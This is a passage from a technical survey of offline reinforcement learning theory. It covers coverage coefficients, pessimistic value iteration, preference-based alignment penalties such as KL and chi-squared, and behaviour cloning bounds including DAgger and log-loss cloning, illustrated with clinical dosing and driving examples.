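To apply these bounds, a clinic would first need $C_\pi$. This coefficient is easy to obtain in a one-step problem, where it depends only on how often each action appears in the data. With several steps, it also depends on which states the target policy would reach, and therefore on the unknown transition probabilities. Jiang and Xie describe it as generally inaccessible for this reason.

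The data is also least informative about the pairs that determine the maximum. None of the small clinic's 1,000 records shows a large cut at a high INR, so the true frequency of this pair is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The target policy would need the large cut for about 30% of patients, so the coefficient at the second visit is at least about 100 and may be infinite. If the clinic has to estimate the 30% from its own records, where six of the 20 large raises led to a high INR, the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 54%. The clinic can therefore detect poor coverage from its records, but it cannot confirm good coverage of pairs that rarely appear in them.

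*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey by an independent researcher, recommends substitutes that a practitioner can compute. One is the leverage score, $\phi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\phi$ in its simplest form, which measures how unusual a proposed action's features are compared with the data. A clinic could calculate it for each recommendation without knowing the transition probabilities, although it still wouldn't know which patient states the policy will lead to. Another is to check whether Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon, which would suggest that the function class is unsuitable. The survey proposes running this check on data from a random policy, which a clinic doesn't have. It acknowledges that completeness can rarely be checked in practice and advises against deployment where coverage is poor.

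The polynomial rates also can't be used to set sample sizes. For 20 decisions, 10 features, a coefficient of 10 and a permitted error of 1 in a return of at most 20, the rate for Zheng's algorithm is more than a trillion trajectories before constants, whereas Petch and colleagues learned their warfarin policy from 22,502 patients. The number actually needed may be far smaller, because an upper bound must hold for the hardest environment that meets the assumptions. The lower bounds show that there are environments where every algorithm fails, but not that warfarin dosing resembles them.

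The results are more useful for deciding what to record. Linking each patient's records into a trajectory preserves information that separate transitions lack. When a machine or a protocol chose the actions, logging the probability of each one makes importance sampling and the 2025 evaluation method possible.

These theorems concern only policy-induced shift. For the heart-valve patients, a coefficient of 2 and unlimited data would give an accurate estimate of the policy's return in the clinic that supplied the data, but not necessarily in the one where the policy will be used.

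## Mathematical results on pessimism

The positive results for policy learning in the previous section assume coverage of every policy the learner might choose. Pessimism, which means choosing actions by a conservative estimate of their value, can often reduce this requirement to coverage of one good policy. A bandit, a problem with one state and one decision, is enough to show why. Its actions are called arms.

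### Lower confidence bounds in a bandit

Suppose every pull of an arm gives a reward between 0 and 1. The records contain 10,000 pulls of arm A, with an average reward of 0.6, and one pull of arm B, with a reward of 1. A greedy rule picks the arm with the highest average reward, so it picks B.

The earlier bound on a classifier's error rate is a case of Hoeffding's inequality, which also applies to average rewards. After $n$ pulls, the width of the confidence interval on either side of the average is $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. For $\delta = 0.05$ this width is 0.014 for A and 1.358 for B. Subtracting it from the averages gives lower confidence bounds of 0.586 and −0.358, so a pessimistic rule picks A. (For both intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, they have to be slightly wider, which changes the bounds to 0.585 and −0.480.)

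Write $\hat r(a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$, $r(a)$ for its true mean and $\Gamma(a)$ for the width. If all the intervals contain the true means, the pessimistic choice $\hat a$ satisfies, for every other arm $a$,

$$r(\hat a) \ge \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \ge \hat r(a) - \Gamma(a) \ge r(a) - 2\,\Gamma(a).$$

The loss compared with any arm is thus at most twice the width of that arm. This bound is 0.03 for A, however rarely anyone pulled B, but 2.7 for B, which is too large to be useful. If B's true mean were 0.9, the pessimistic rule would lose 0.3 and never detect the loss.

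Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, attribute the failure of the greedy rule to a spurious correlation. Each arm's estimation error is zero on average, but the rule uses the same data to estimate the arms and to choose between them, so the error of the chosen arm tends to be positive. The problem persists even when most of the data comes from the best arm. In an example from Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, the best arm always pays 1/2, and the other arms pay 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. If the data contains one pull from each of ten such arms, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1, and the greedy rule then prefers it. The paper proves that for any dataset of $n \geq 500$ pulls, there is a bandit in which the best arm accounts for over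 90% of the pulls and the greedy rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. The pessimistic rule's loss in such problems shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Pessimistic value iteration

With several decisions, the learner can apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the last decision. This is the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues. Number the decisions $t = 0, \ldots, H-1$ and set $\hat V_H = 0$. For each earlier step the learner computes

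$$\hat Q_t(s,a) = \max\Big\{0,\ \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{s'}\big[\hat V_{t+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_t(s,a)\Big\}, \qquad \hat V_t(s) = \max_a \hat Q_t(s,a),$$

where the hats mark estimates from the data. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_t$. The penalty $\Gamma_t(s,a)$ must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error of the estimated backup for all states, actions and steps at once. (Jin and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ and also cap the values at the largest possible remaining return.)

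Take the small clinic, where a wrong guess about large cuts at a high INR made the large raise look best. Suppose that at the second visit its clinicians made a small raise for every patient with a low INR and left the dose unchanged for every patient in range. Three of the six small cuts at a high INR worked, and all other estimates happen to equal the true probabilities. With the widths from the bandit, the values at the second visit are:

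| State and action | Records | Estimated value | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, small raise | 394 | 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.532 |
| In range, no change | 600 | 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.845 |
| High, small cut | 6 | 0.5 | 0.554 | 0 |
| High, large cut | 0 | none | 1 | 0 |

At the first visit the possible returns range from 0 to 1.9, so the widths are 1.9 times as large: 0.082 for the 980 small raises and 0.577 for the 20 large ones. The pessimistic value of the small raise is

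$$0.6 + 0.9\,(0.4 \times 0.532 + 0.6 \times 0.845) - 0.082 = 1.165,$$

while that of the large raise is 0.527. Most of this difference comes from the penalty on the large raise itself. But even without any penalty at the first visit the small raise would win, by 1.247 to 1.104, because the large raise leads to states whose values are now zero.

The proof that this works has two steps. First, $\hat V_0$ is at most the true return of $\hat\pi$. The penalty exceeds the estimation error, so no $\hat Q_t$ is higher than the true backup of $\hat V_{t+1}$, and if $\hat V_{t+1}$ doesn't overstate the value of following $\hat\pi$, then neither does $\hat V_t$. Second, take any comparison policy $\pi$. Each $\hat Q_t$ is at most $2\Gamma_t$ below the true backup, and $\hat V_t$ is at least as high as $\hat Q_t$ for the action of $\pi$. Following $\pi$ from the first decision to the last therefore adds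 up the shortfalls at the pairs that $\pi$ visits. Together these steps give

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2 \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\Gamma_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The expectation is over the path of the comparison policy, which doesn't depend on the data. A greedy learner has no such bound, because its loss also includes its own estimation errors along the path of $\hat\pi$, and it chose $\hat\pi$ partly because of those errors. In the clinic, the penalties along the cautious policy's path add up to 0.137, so the learned policy's value is at most 0.274 below the cautious policy's.

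The method also works with linear features. In a linear MDP, Jin and colleagues use the penalty $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector of the state and action, $\Lambda$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data plus the identity matrix, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The penalty is essentially the leverage score that Steier recommends as a check on coverage. Jin and colleagues show that no method can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than factors of the number of features and the horizon.

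The theorem holds without a fixed behaviour policy or a minimum of coverage, but it requires that the data come from the MDP in which the policy will act. Penalties computed from the old clinic's records would be just as small for the heart-valve patients, even though the estimates would be wrong for them.

### Coverage of a single policy

The bound above shows why it suffices to cover one good policy. Penalties shrink with the square root of the number of records, and only those on the path of the comparison policy count. For an MDP with $S$ states and no fixed last step, Hoeffding penalties are about $1/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{n\,d^D(s,a)}\big)$. By the definition of the concentrability coefficient, $d^D(s,a)$ is at least $d^\pi(s,a)/C_\pi$. For a policy that takes one action per state, the loss is therefore, up to constants and logarithms, at most

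$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\Gamma(s,a) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s \sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\, d^\pi(s,\pi(s))}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C_\pi}{n}}.$$

The coefficients of other policies don't appear in the bound. For the clinic's cautious policy, $C_\pi$ is about 1.02. For the policy of large raises, the ratio is 50 at the first visit, where only 20 of the 1,000 patients got a large raise. It may be infinite at the second, because the records contain no example of the large cut that this policy makes at a high INR. A learner that needs the data to cover both policies has no useful guarantee, but the pessimistic learner has a good one relative to the cautious policy.

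According to this calculation, the amount of data needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$. Rashidinejad and colleagues had a fifth power, since they used a fresh part of the data in each iteration. The optimal power is three, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method needs

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{S\,C^\star_{\text{clipped}}}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

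transitions, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can need fewer in the worst case. Here $S$ is the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss compared with the optimal policy when each reward is between 0 and 1. The last symbol is a clipped version of the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy,

$$C^\star_{\text{clipped}} = \max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d^\star(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^D(s,a)},$$

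where $d^\star$ is the optimal policy's occupancy. Suppose that there are 100 states and the optimal policy spends half its time at one pair, which makes up 1% of the data. The ordinary ratio for this pair is 50 but the clipped ratio is 1, because a pair needs only so many records, however often the policy visits it.

Li and colleagues reuse the whole dataset in every iteration and choose smaller penalties where the value of the next state varies little, using a Bernstein bound instead of Hoeffding's. Their formula holds for every permitted loss $\varepsilon$, whereas some earlier methods reached the optimal rate only after a very large initial sample. In problems with $H$ decisions, for example, this sample could be on the order of $H^9$ times the number of states $S$ times the coefficient. The required number of transitions can also be far smaller than the number of transition probabilities,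 which is $S^2$ times the number of actions, so the learner can find a good policy without an accurate model of the environment.

The formula describes how the required sample size scales, but it doesn't give the size itself. For 100 states, a coefficient of 2, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 0.2 in a return of at most 10, the formula equals 5 million. With the constants from Li and colleagues' proofs, about 200 transitions are provably too few in the worst case and more than 15 trillion are provably enough.

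These results cover only tabular problems, which have few enough states to keep a separate estimate for each. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that the limits for such problems have only recently been settled, and not yet for all types of MDP. They call it an open question whether methods that learn values directly, without storing a model of the environment, can be optimal in all regimes while using less memory.

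### Bellman-consistent pessimism

In a large state space most states appear at most once, so a penalty based on counts would rule out almost everything. Linear features provide a substitute, but for neural networks and other general function classes no reliable penalty for each state and action is known. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid such penalties. For each candidate policy $\pi$, their learner

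1. collects all functions $f$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ whose Bellman error for $\pi$ on the data is below a threshold,
2. takes the lowest return that any of these functions predicts from the starting state, and
3. chooses the policy for which this lowest prediction is highest.

This is less pessimistic than lowering every estimate separately. Suppose a decision leads to one of two states with equal probability, and only two functions fit the data. One gives the states the values 0.9 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Taking the lowest value in each state gives an average of 0.3, even though both functions give an average of 0.6.

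If the threshold is high enough, the true Q-values of each policy are among the functions it keeps. The lowest prediction $\underline{J}(\pi)$ is then at most the true return $J(\pi)$. Since the learner chose $\hat\pi$ for its high $\underline{J}$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) - \underline{J}(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) - \underline{J}(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the error of a single function in evaluating the comparison policy, and the Bellman error identity from the previous section limits it. The result is

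$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. This is almost the same as the bound for evaluating one known policy. Xie and colleagues in fact replace $C_\pi$ with a smaller quantity, the largest factor by which any function's squared Bellman error grows between the data and the policy's occupancy. They also add a term for the part of the policy's path that the data doesn't cover. This term vanishes if all the functions that fit the data agree there.

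The theorem assumes realizability and Bellman completeness for every candidate policy. Searching through all policies and functions in this way is infeasible, so Xie and colleagues also give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

### The dispute over optimality

These guarantees don't show that pessimism is the best way to choose. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study bandits in which arm $i$ has a fixed number of recorded pulls $n_i$ and the rule picks the arm with the highest value of

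$$\hat r(i) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which favours arms with few pulls. For every $\alpha$ in a range from full pessimism to full optimism, the worst-case loss is provably at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/\min_i n_i}$, where $k$ is the number of arms, $n_i$ is the number of times arm $i$ was pulled, and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. No rule can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, so all these rules are minimax optimal, meaning that they have the lowest possible worst-case loss up to such factors.

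The bandit with arms A and B shows what this leaves out. Let A's mean be 0.6 and let B pay either 0 or 1, with an unknown mean $p$. The pessimistic rule always picks A and loses up to 0.4, when $p = 1$. The optimistic rule always picks B and loses up to 0.6, when $p = 0$. The greedy rule picks B only if its one pull paid 1, so its expected loss is $p\,(0.6-p)$ for $p$ below 0.6, which is at most 0.09, and at most 0.04 for higher values. The greedy rule therefore has the smallest worst-case expected loss of the three. But with 50 arms like B, each with one pull and a mean of 0.05, there is a 92% probability that at least one paid 1. The greedy rule then picks such an arm and loses 0.55, so its expected loss is 0.51. The pessimistic rule still can't lose more than 0.4.

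Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule for learning from logged data is nearly optimal in every problem, although good exploration rules achieve this when the learner can keep experimenting. Any rule that is optimal in one bandit has an arbitrarily larger loss than the best rule in some other bandit.

However, the rules do well under different conditions. The pessimistic rule needs one good arm with many pulls. The optimistic rule needs many pulls of every arm that is worse than some good arm, so that it can rule those arms out. If a random half of ten arms has unlimited data and the others have one pull each, the upper bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least 99.6%. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism did best when the behaviour policy had mostly pulled a good arm, and optimism did best when that policy had rarely pulled the near-optimal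 arms.

Pessimism is optimal in a narrower sense. Xiao and colleagues give less weight to losses in problems where the best arm's value is harder to predict from the data, and pessimism does best on this weighted criterion. That value is hard to predict when the best arm has few pulls, so large losses count for less in exactly the problems where pessimism does badly.

This also explains why the two groups of theorems don't contradict each other. Rashidinejad and colleagues and Li and colleagues consider only problems in which the data covers the optimal policy to a stated degree, while Xiao and colleagues allow the best arm to be one that has hardly been tried. Pessimism is therefore well justified for a clinic whose clinicians already use good doses reasonably often, but if they avoid the best dose, a pessimistic learner will avoid it too.

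Even when coverage is good, picking the most frequently pulled arm can be better than pessimism. Its error shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls if the best arm accounts for more than half of them. If the best arm accounts for 80 of 100 pulls, the expected loss is below one in a billion, whereas the guarantee for pessimism is on the order of 0.1. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the penalty makes the pessimistic rule optimal both in this case and when the best arm is rarer. This conflict disappears with two or more states and one decision, where the pessimistic rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every coefficient $C^\star \ge 1$ of the optimal policy, with a loss of about $\sqrt{S(C^\star-1)/n} + S/n$.

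### A lower bound for methods that learn only optimal values

Bellman-consistent pessimism evaluates each candidate policy separately. Many practical algorithms, including conservative Q-learning (CQL), instead approximate only $Q^\star$, the Q-values of the optimal policy. As the previous section noted, Liu and colleagues proved that coverage of the optimal policy is not enough for this approach, even with realizability and completeness.

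Their construction has three decisions:

1. At the start, the learner chooses between $u$ and $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability $1/2$ and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability $1/2 + \Delta$ and leads to a random state in group B. The groups are equally large and contain very many states.
2. Each of these states has only one action, which pays nothing. It leads from group A to a state $s_A$ and from group B to a state $s_B$.
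3. In $s_A$ and $s_B$ there are three actions, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One of $x$ and $y$ is a trap that pays −2 in both states. The other pays 1 in $s_A$ and 0 in $s_B$. Action $z$ pays 0 in $s_A$ and 1 in $s_B$.

The optimal policy goes through group B and then takes $z$, for a return of $3/2 + \Delta$. The data contains $u$ and $v$ equally often at the start and only $z$ at the end, so it covers the optimal policy with a coefficient of 2. The learner can't safely take $x$ or $y$, because the data doesn't show which one is the trap. It has to take $z$ at the end, which gives a reward only if its first action led to group B.

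The value functions don't help the learner choose, because every state in the two groups has an optimal value of 1. This is because the best action in both $s_A$ and $s_B$ gives a reward of 1. The class contains only four functions, which differ in whether $u$ or $v$ is better and in whether $x$ or $y$ is the trap. The records are separate transitions, so the learner can link a first action to its final state only by finding the same intermediate state in two records. This takes on the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$ samples, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Otherwise, the learner has to detect the difference of $\Delta$ in the first rewards, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples.

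With $\Delta = 0.01$ and a huge number of states, the learner needs about 10,000 samples to tell $u$ from $v$. With fewer, it has to guess and loses 0.505 on average. In a bandit, a learner that can't tell apart two arms that differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01. Whole trajectories would solve this three-step version, because each would show where the first action led. But Liu and colleagues extend the construction to longer episodes, where even whole trajectories are not enough unless their number is exponential in the horizon or grows with $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$ or $1/\Delta^2$.

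They conclude that the problem has two parts. Let the data narrow $\mathcal{F}$ down to a set of plausible functions, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments whose $Q^\star$ is one of them. For an environment $M$, write $\pi_M$ for the optimal policy in $M$ and $D(M)$ for the largest squared average Bellman error in $M$ of any plausible function along the path of $\pi_M$. The learner draws its policy at random from a distribution $\rho$ of its choice, and $L_M(\rho)$ is the average amount by which its return in $M$ falls short of that of $\pi_M$. Then for any $\lambda > 0$, the best choice of $\rho$ has an expected loss of at most

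$$\underbrace{\min_\rho \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \big[L_M(\rho) - \lambda D(M)\big]}_{\text{decision complexity}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda D(M^\star)}_{\text{estimation error}},$$

where $M^\star$ is the true environment. The inequality holds because $M^\star$ is one of the environments in the maximum, so adding $\lambda D(M^\star)$ cancels the subtracted term. In the construction, $D(M)$ is only $\Delta^2 = 0.0001$, since the plausible functions are nearly right along the optimal path. The decision complexity is still about 0.5 for moderate $\lambda$, because no policy is good in all the plausible environments.

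This split also exposes a weakness in a common form of pessimism. Suppose two plausible functions assign values to the actions $x$ and $y$. The first assigns 1 and 0, and the second assigns 0.49 and 0.51. Some methods for $Q^\star$ select the function with the lowest optimal value, which is the second, and take its best action, $y$. If the first function is correct, they lose 1. A learner that compares the worst-case value of each action picks $x$ and loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues design their decision rule to recover the robustness that comes from comparing actions this way.

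Their positive results need a further condition that makes decisions easier. One sufficient condition is that the best action in every state beats the second-best by a clear gap, provided the values can be estimated, for example under Bellman completeness. The bound on the loss is then inversely proportional to the gap. Another is a penalty in the objective for departing from a reference policy, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty common in training language models. For linear function classes, earlier work they cite showed that completeness and partial coverage are enough.

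### Language models trained on stored preferences

A language model is a policy in which the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. In offline alignment, developers collect pairs of responses from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and people mark the one they prefer. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$, and that people prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r(x,a')-r(x,a)})$. Developers fit an estimated reward $\hat r$ to the comparisons and then train the model to maximise

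$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat r(x,a) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It should keep the model close to responses for which $\hat r$ is reliable. Nevertheless, developers often observe overoptimisation: the estimated reward keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas the uncertainty about a policy's reward depends on the ratio itself, through the coverage coefficient

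$$\mathcal{C}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose the starting model gives one response with a probability of one in a million, so it is probably missing from the comparisons. Its true reward is 0 but its estimated reward is 2, while every other response has a true and estimated reward of 1. The policy that maximises the KL objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the rare response's probability grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, relative to the others, and the trained model gives it 99.8% of the time. The KL penalty is only about 0.7, less than the apparent gain of 1, even though $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is almost a million.

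The chi-squared divergence is $\mathcal{C}^\pi - 1$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence, with $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy raises the probability of the rare response by a factor of only 11, to about one in 90,000. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.42$ would also limit the factor to 11, but it would restrict well-supported choices too. If two responses are equally common and the data clearly shows that one is better by 1, this KL penalty leaves the worse response with a probability of 8%, while the chi-squared penalty removes it entirely.

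Huang and colleagues turn this into a method called $\chi$PO (chi-PO) by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the implied reward of a response and fits these rewards to the recorded preferences. $\chi$PO replaces $\ln z$ with $z + \ln z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which corresponds to a combined chi-squared and KL penalty. The number of comparisons it needs to compete with a given policy grows with that policy's $\mathcal{C}^\pi$, not with the largest coefficient over all policies. The starting model has a coefficient of 1, so with enough comparisons the trained model is never much worse than it. Overoptimisation is thus partly a fault of existing algorithms, because a better policy can be learned from the same data.

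The guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which may be circular, coverage of a single policy is not enough for any method to succeed. They also show that a rival remedy, which combines DPO with ordinary supervised training on the starting model's responses, lacks such a guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, an unrealistic condition for language models.

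The positive result for KL penalties by Liu and colleagues seems to conflict with this because the two papers use different measures of performance. Liu and colleagues include the penalty in the return to be maximised, and their constants grow without limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero. Huang and colleagues measure only the true reward, so in their analysis the penalty helps only if it prevents errors.

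Later work has extended pessimism from single responses to tasks with many steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study data in which each trajectory has only an overall score, or people have compared whole trajectories. Their learner fits hidden rewards for each step. It evaluates its current policy with rewards and values that fit the data but make the policy look bad relative to the recorded actions, and improves the policy using those values. With overall scores, it needs about $H^4 C_\pi/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy $\pi$, where $H$ is the horizon and $C_\pi$ measures coverage. The factor $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable even with two actions and deterministic transitions. Pairwise comparisons give the same dependence on $H$ and $C_\pi$, apart from constants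 that depend on the preference model.

These results assume that the goal is to maximize the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for $H$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps, even when the data covers the best policy well.

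## Theory and tests of policies that copy an expert

Behaviour cloning avoids overestimating values because it only copies the recorded actions, usually those of a competent expert. However, the learned policy is imperfect, and a wrong action can lead to a state that the expert never visited. The policy has no examples to follow there, so it is more likely to go wrong again, a problem known as compounding error.

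### ALVINN

An early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The network was tiny by current standards, with an input of 30 by 32 pixels, five hidden units and 30 output units for directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how it learned on the road. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the network learned to match the driver's steering direction to the camera image. After about five minutes, it could drive by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not encountered.

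A policy trained on the driver's images alone would not have been safe. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the images never show how to get back there from the edge. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift and rotate each image, showing the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to the side and at an angle of up to 6 degrees. This gave 14 extra images per original, each with a steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. The method requires knowing the geometry of the camera and the road. A clinic has no comparable way to compute what its clinicians would have prescribed for patients they never saw.

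The extra images did not protect the network against environment shift. On a dirt road with a ditch on the right, ALVINN learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove the same road in the opposite direction, the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that an earlier version, trained on simulated roads, failed at sharp curves when those roads had been straighter than the real one.

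### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how quickly such errors can add up. Let $b$ be the expert's policy and $\pi$ the copy, both choosing one action per state. Rewards at each of the $H$ steps are between 0 and 1 and are not discounted. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy disagrees with the expert in a state that the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

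Until its first mistake, the copy does exactly what the expert would have done and is therefore in a state the expert would have reached. So the probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on, the copy can lose at most the rewards of the remaining $H-t$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(b) - J(\pi) \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t) \le H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\varepsilon_t = H^2\varepsilon.$$

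A policy that copies an expert with a 1% error rate per step would make one mistake on average in a 100-step episode if mistakes had no effect on later states. When they do, the quadratic bound on the expected number of mistakes is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, or one at every step.

The bound is exact for a copy that always errs at the first step, never errs elsewhere on the expert's path and can't recover. Its average error rate is 1%, but it loses all 100 steps. If the copy instead has an independent 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average. Losses are much smaller where mistakes are easy to correct. The error rate on held-out expert data is the same in all these cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

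### DAgger

The quadratic term arises because $\varepsilon$ measures mistakes in the expert's states, whereas the copy acts in its own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to collect the missing data with a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first copy on the expert's demonstrations.
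2. Let the copy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new copy on all of it, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps the copy that does best on validation data.

To see why this helps, let the copy replace the expert one step at a time. Each replacement costs the difference between two of the expert's Q-values, in a state that the copy itself reaches:

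$$J(b) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\big[Q^b(s_t,b(s_t)) - Q^b(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big] \le u\,H\,\varepsilon_\pi.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the error rate in the copy's own states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover at a cost of 2, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps would add at most 2 to the total cost, instead of 100. At the edge of a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

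Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With ordinary cloning, more laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were all similar and showed no recoveries. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's player learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units of stages about 4,250 units long. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the previous letter was the only input that depended on the learner's own output, and accuracy per character rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

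Besides logged data, DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training to label states that the expert would normally avoid. Its theoretical guarantee requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. Unfinished policies also have to act in the real environment, which is harmless in a game but can be dangerous in a clinic, although the expert can reduce the danger by taking some of the actions in early rounds. The guarantee also depends on how well a single policy can fit all the collected states. A simple model may fit the expert's usual states well but this wider set poorly.

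### Cloning with log loss

For years the quadratic bound seemed to show that cloning is unsuitable for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised this view. They studied cloning with log loss, which chooses the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \ln\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

over $n$ recorded trajectories. Developers already train most language models this way. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the learned policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

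$$J(b) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The horizon does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 8.5% of $R$, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof counts trajectories with at least one mistake, not individual mistakes. The copy and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting, and the shift from the expert's states to the copy's does not affect it. The loss of reward is at most $R$ times that probability. Because log loss adds up over the steps, minimising it finds the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the probability of a disagreement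 to about $8\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A policy that errs independently in 1% of steps will err at least once in 63% of 100-step trajectories. Foster and colleagues show that training with log loss on enough trajectories would produce a lower error rate. Longer trajectories require more accuracy per step, but they also contain more steps to learn from.

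The result requires the candidates to include the expert's policy, which is the realizability assumption from the theory of value estimation. If the best candidate errs in 1% of steps, cloning can again lose all 100 steps, however much data there is. The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as neural networks usually do. Fitting a separate policy for each step adds so many candidates that $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. Even with shared parameters, the loss grows linearly with the horizon if each step can earn a reward of 1, because $R$ then equals $H$. For experts who act randomly, the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general.

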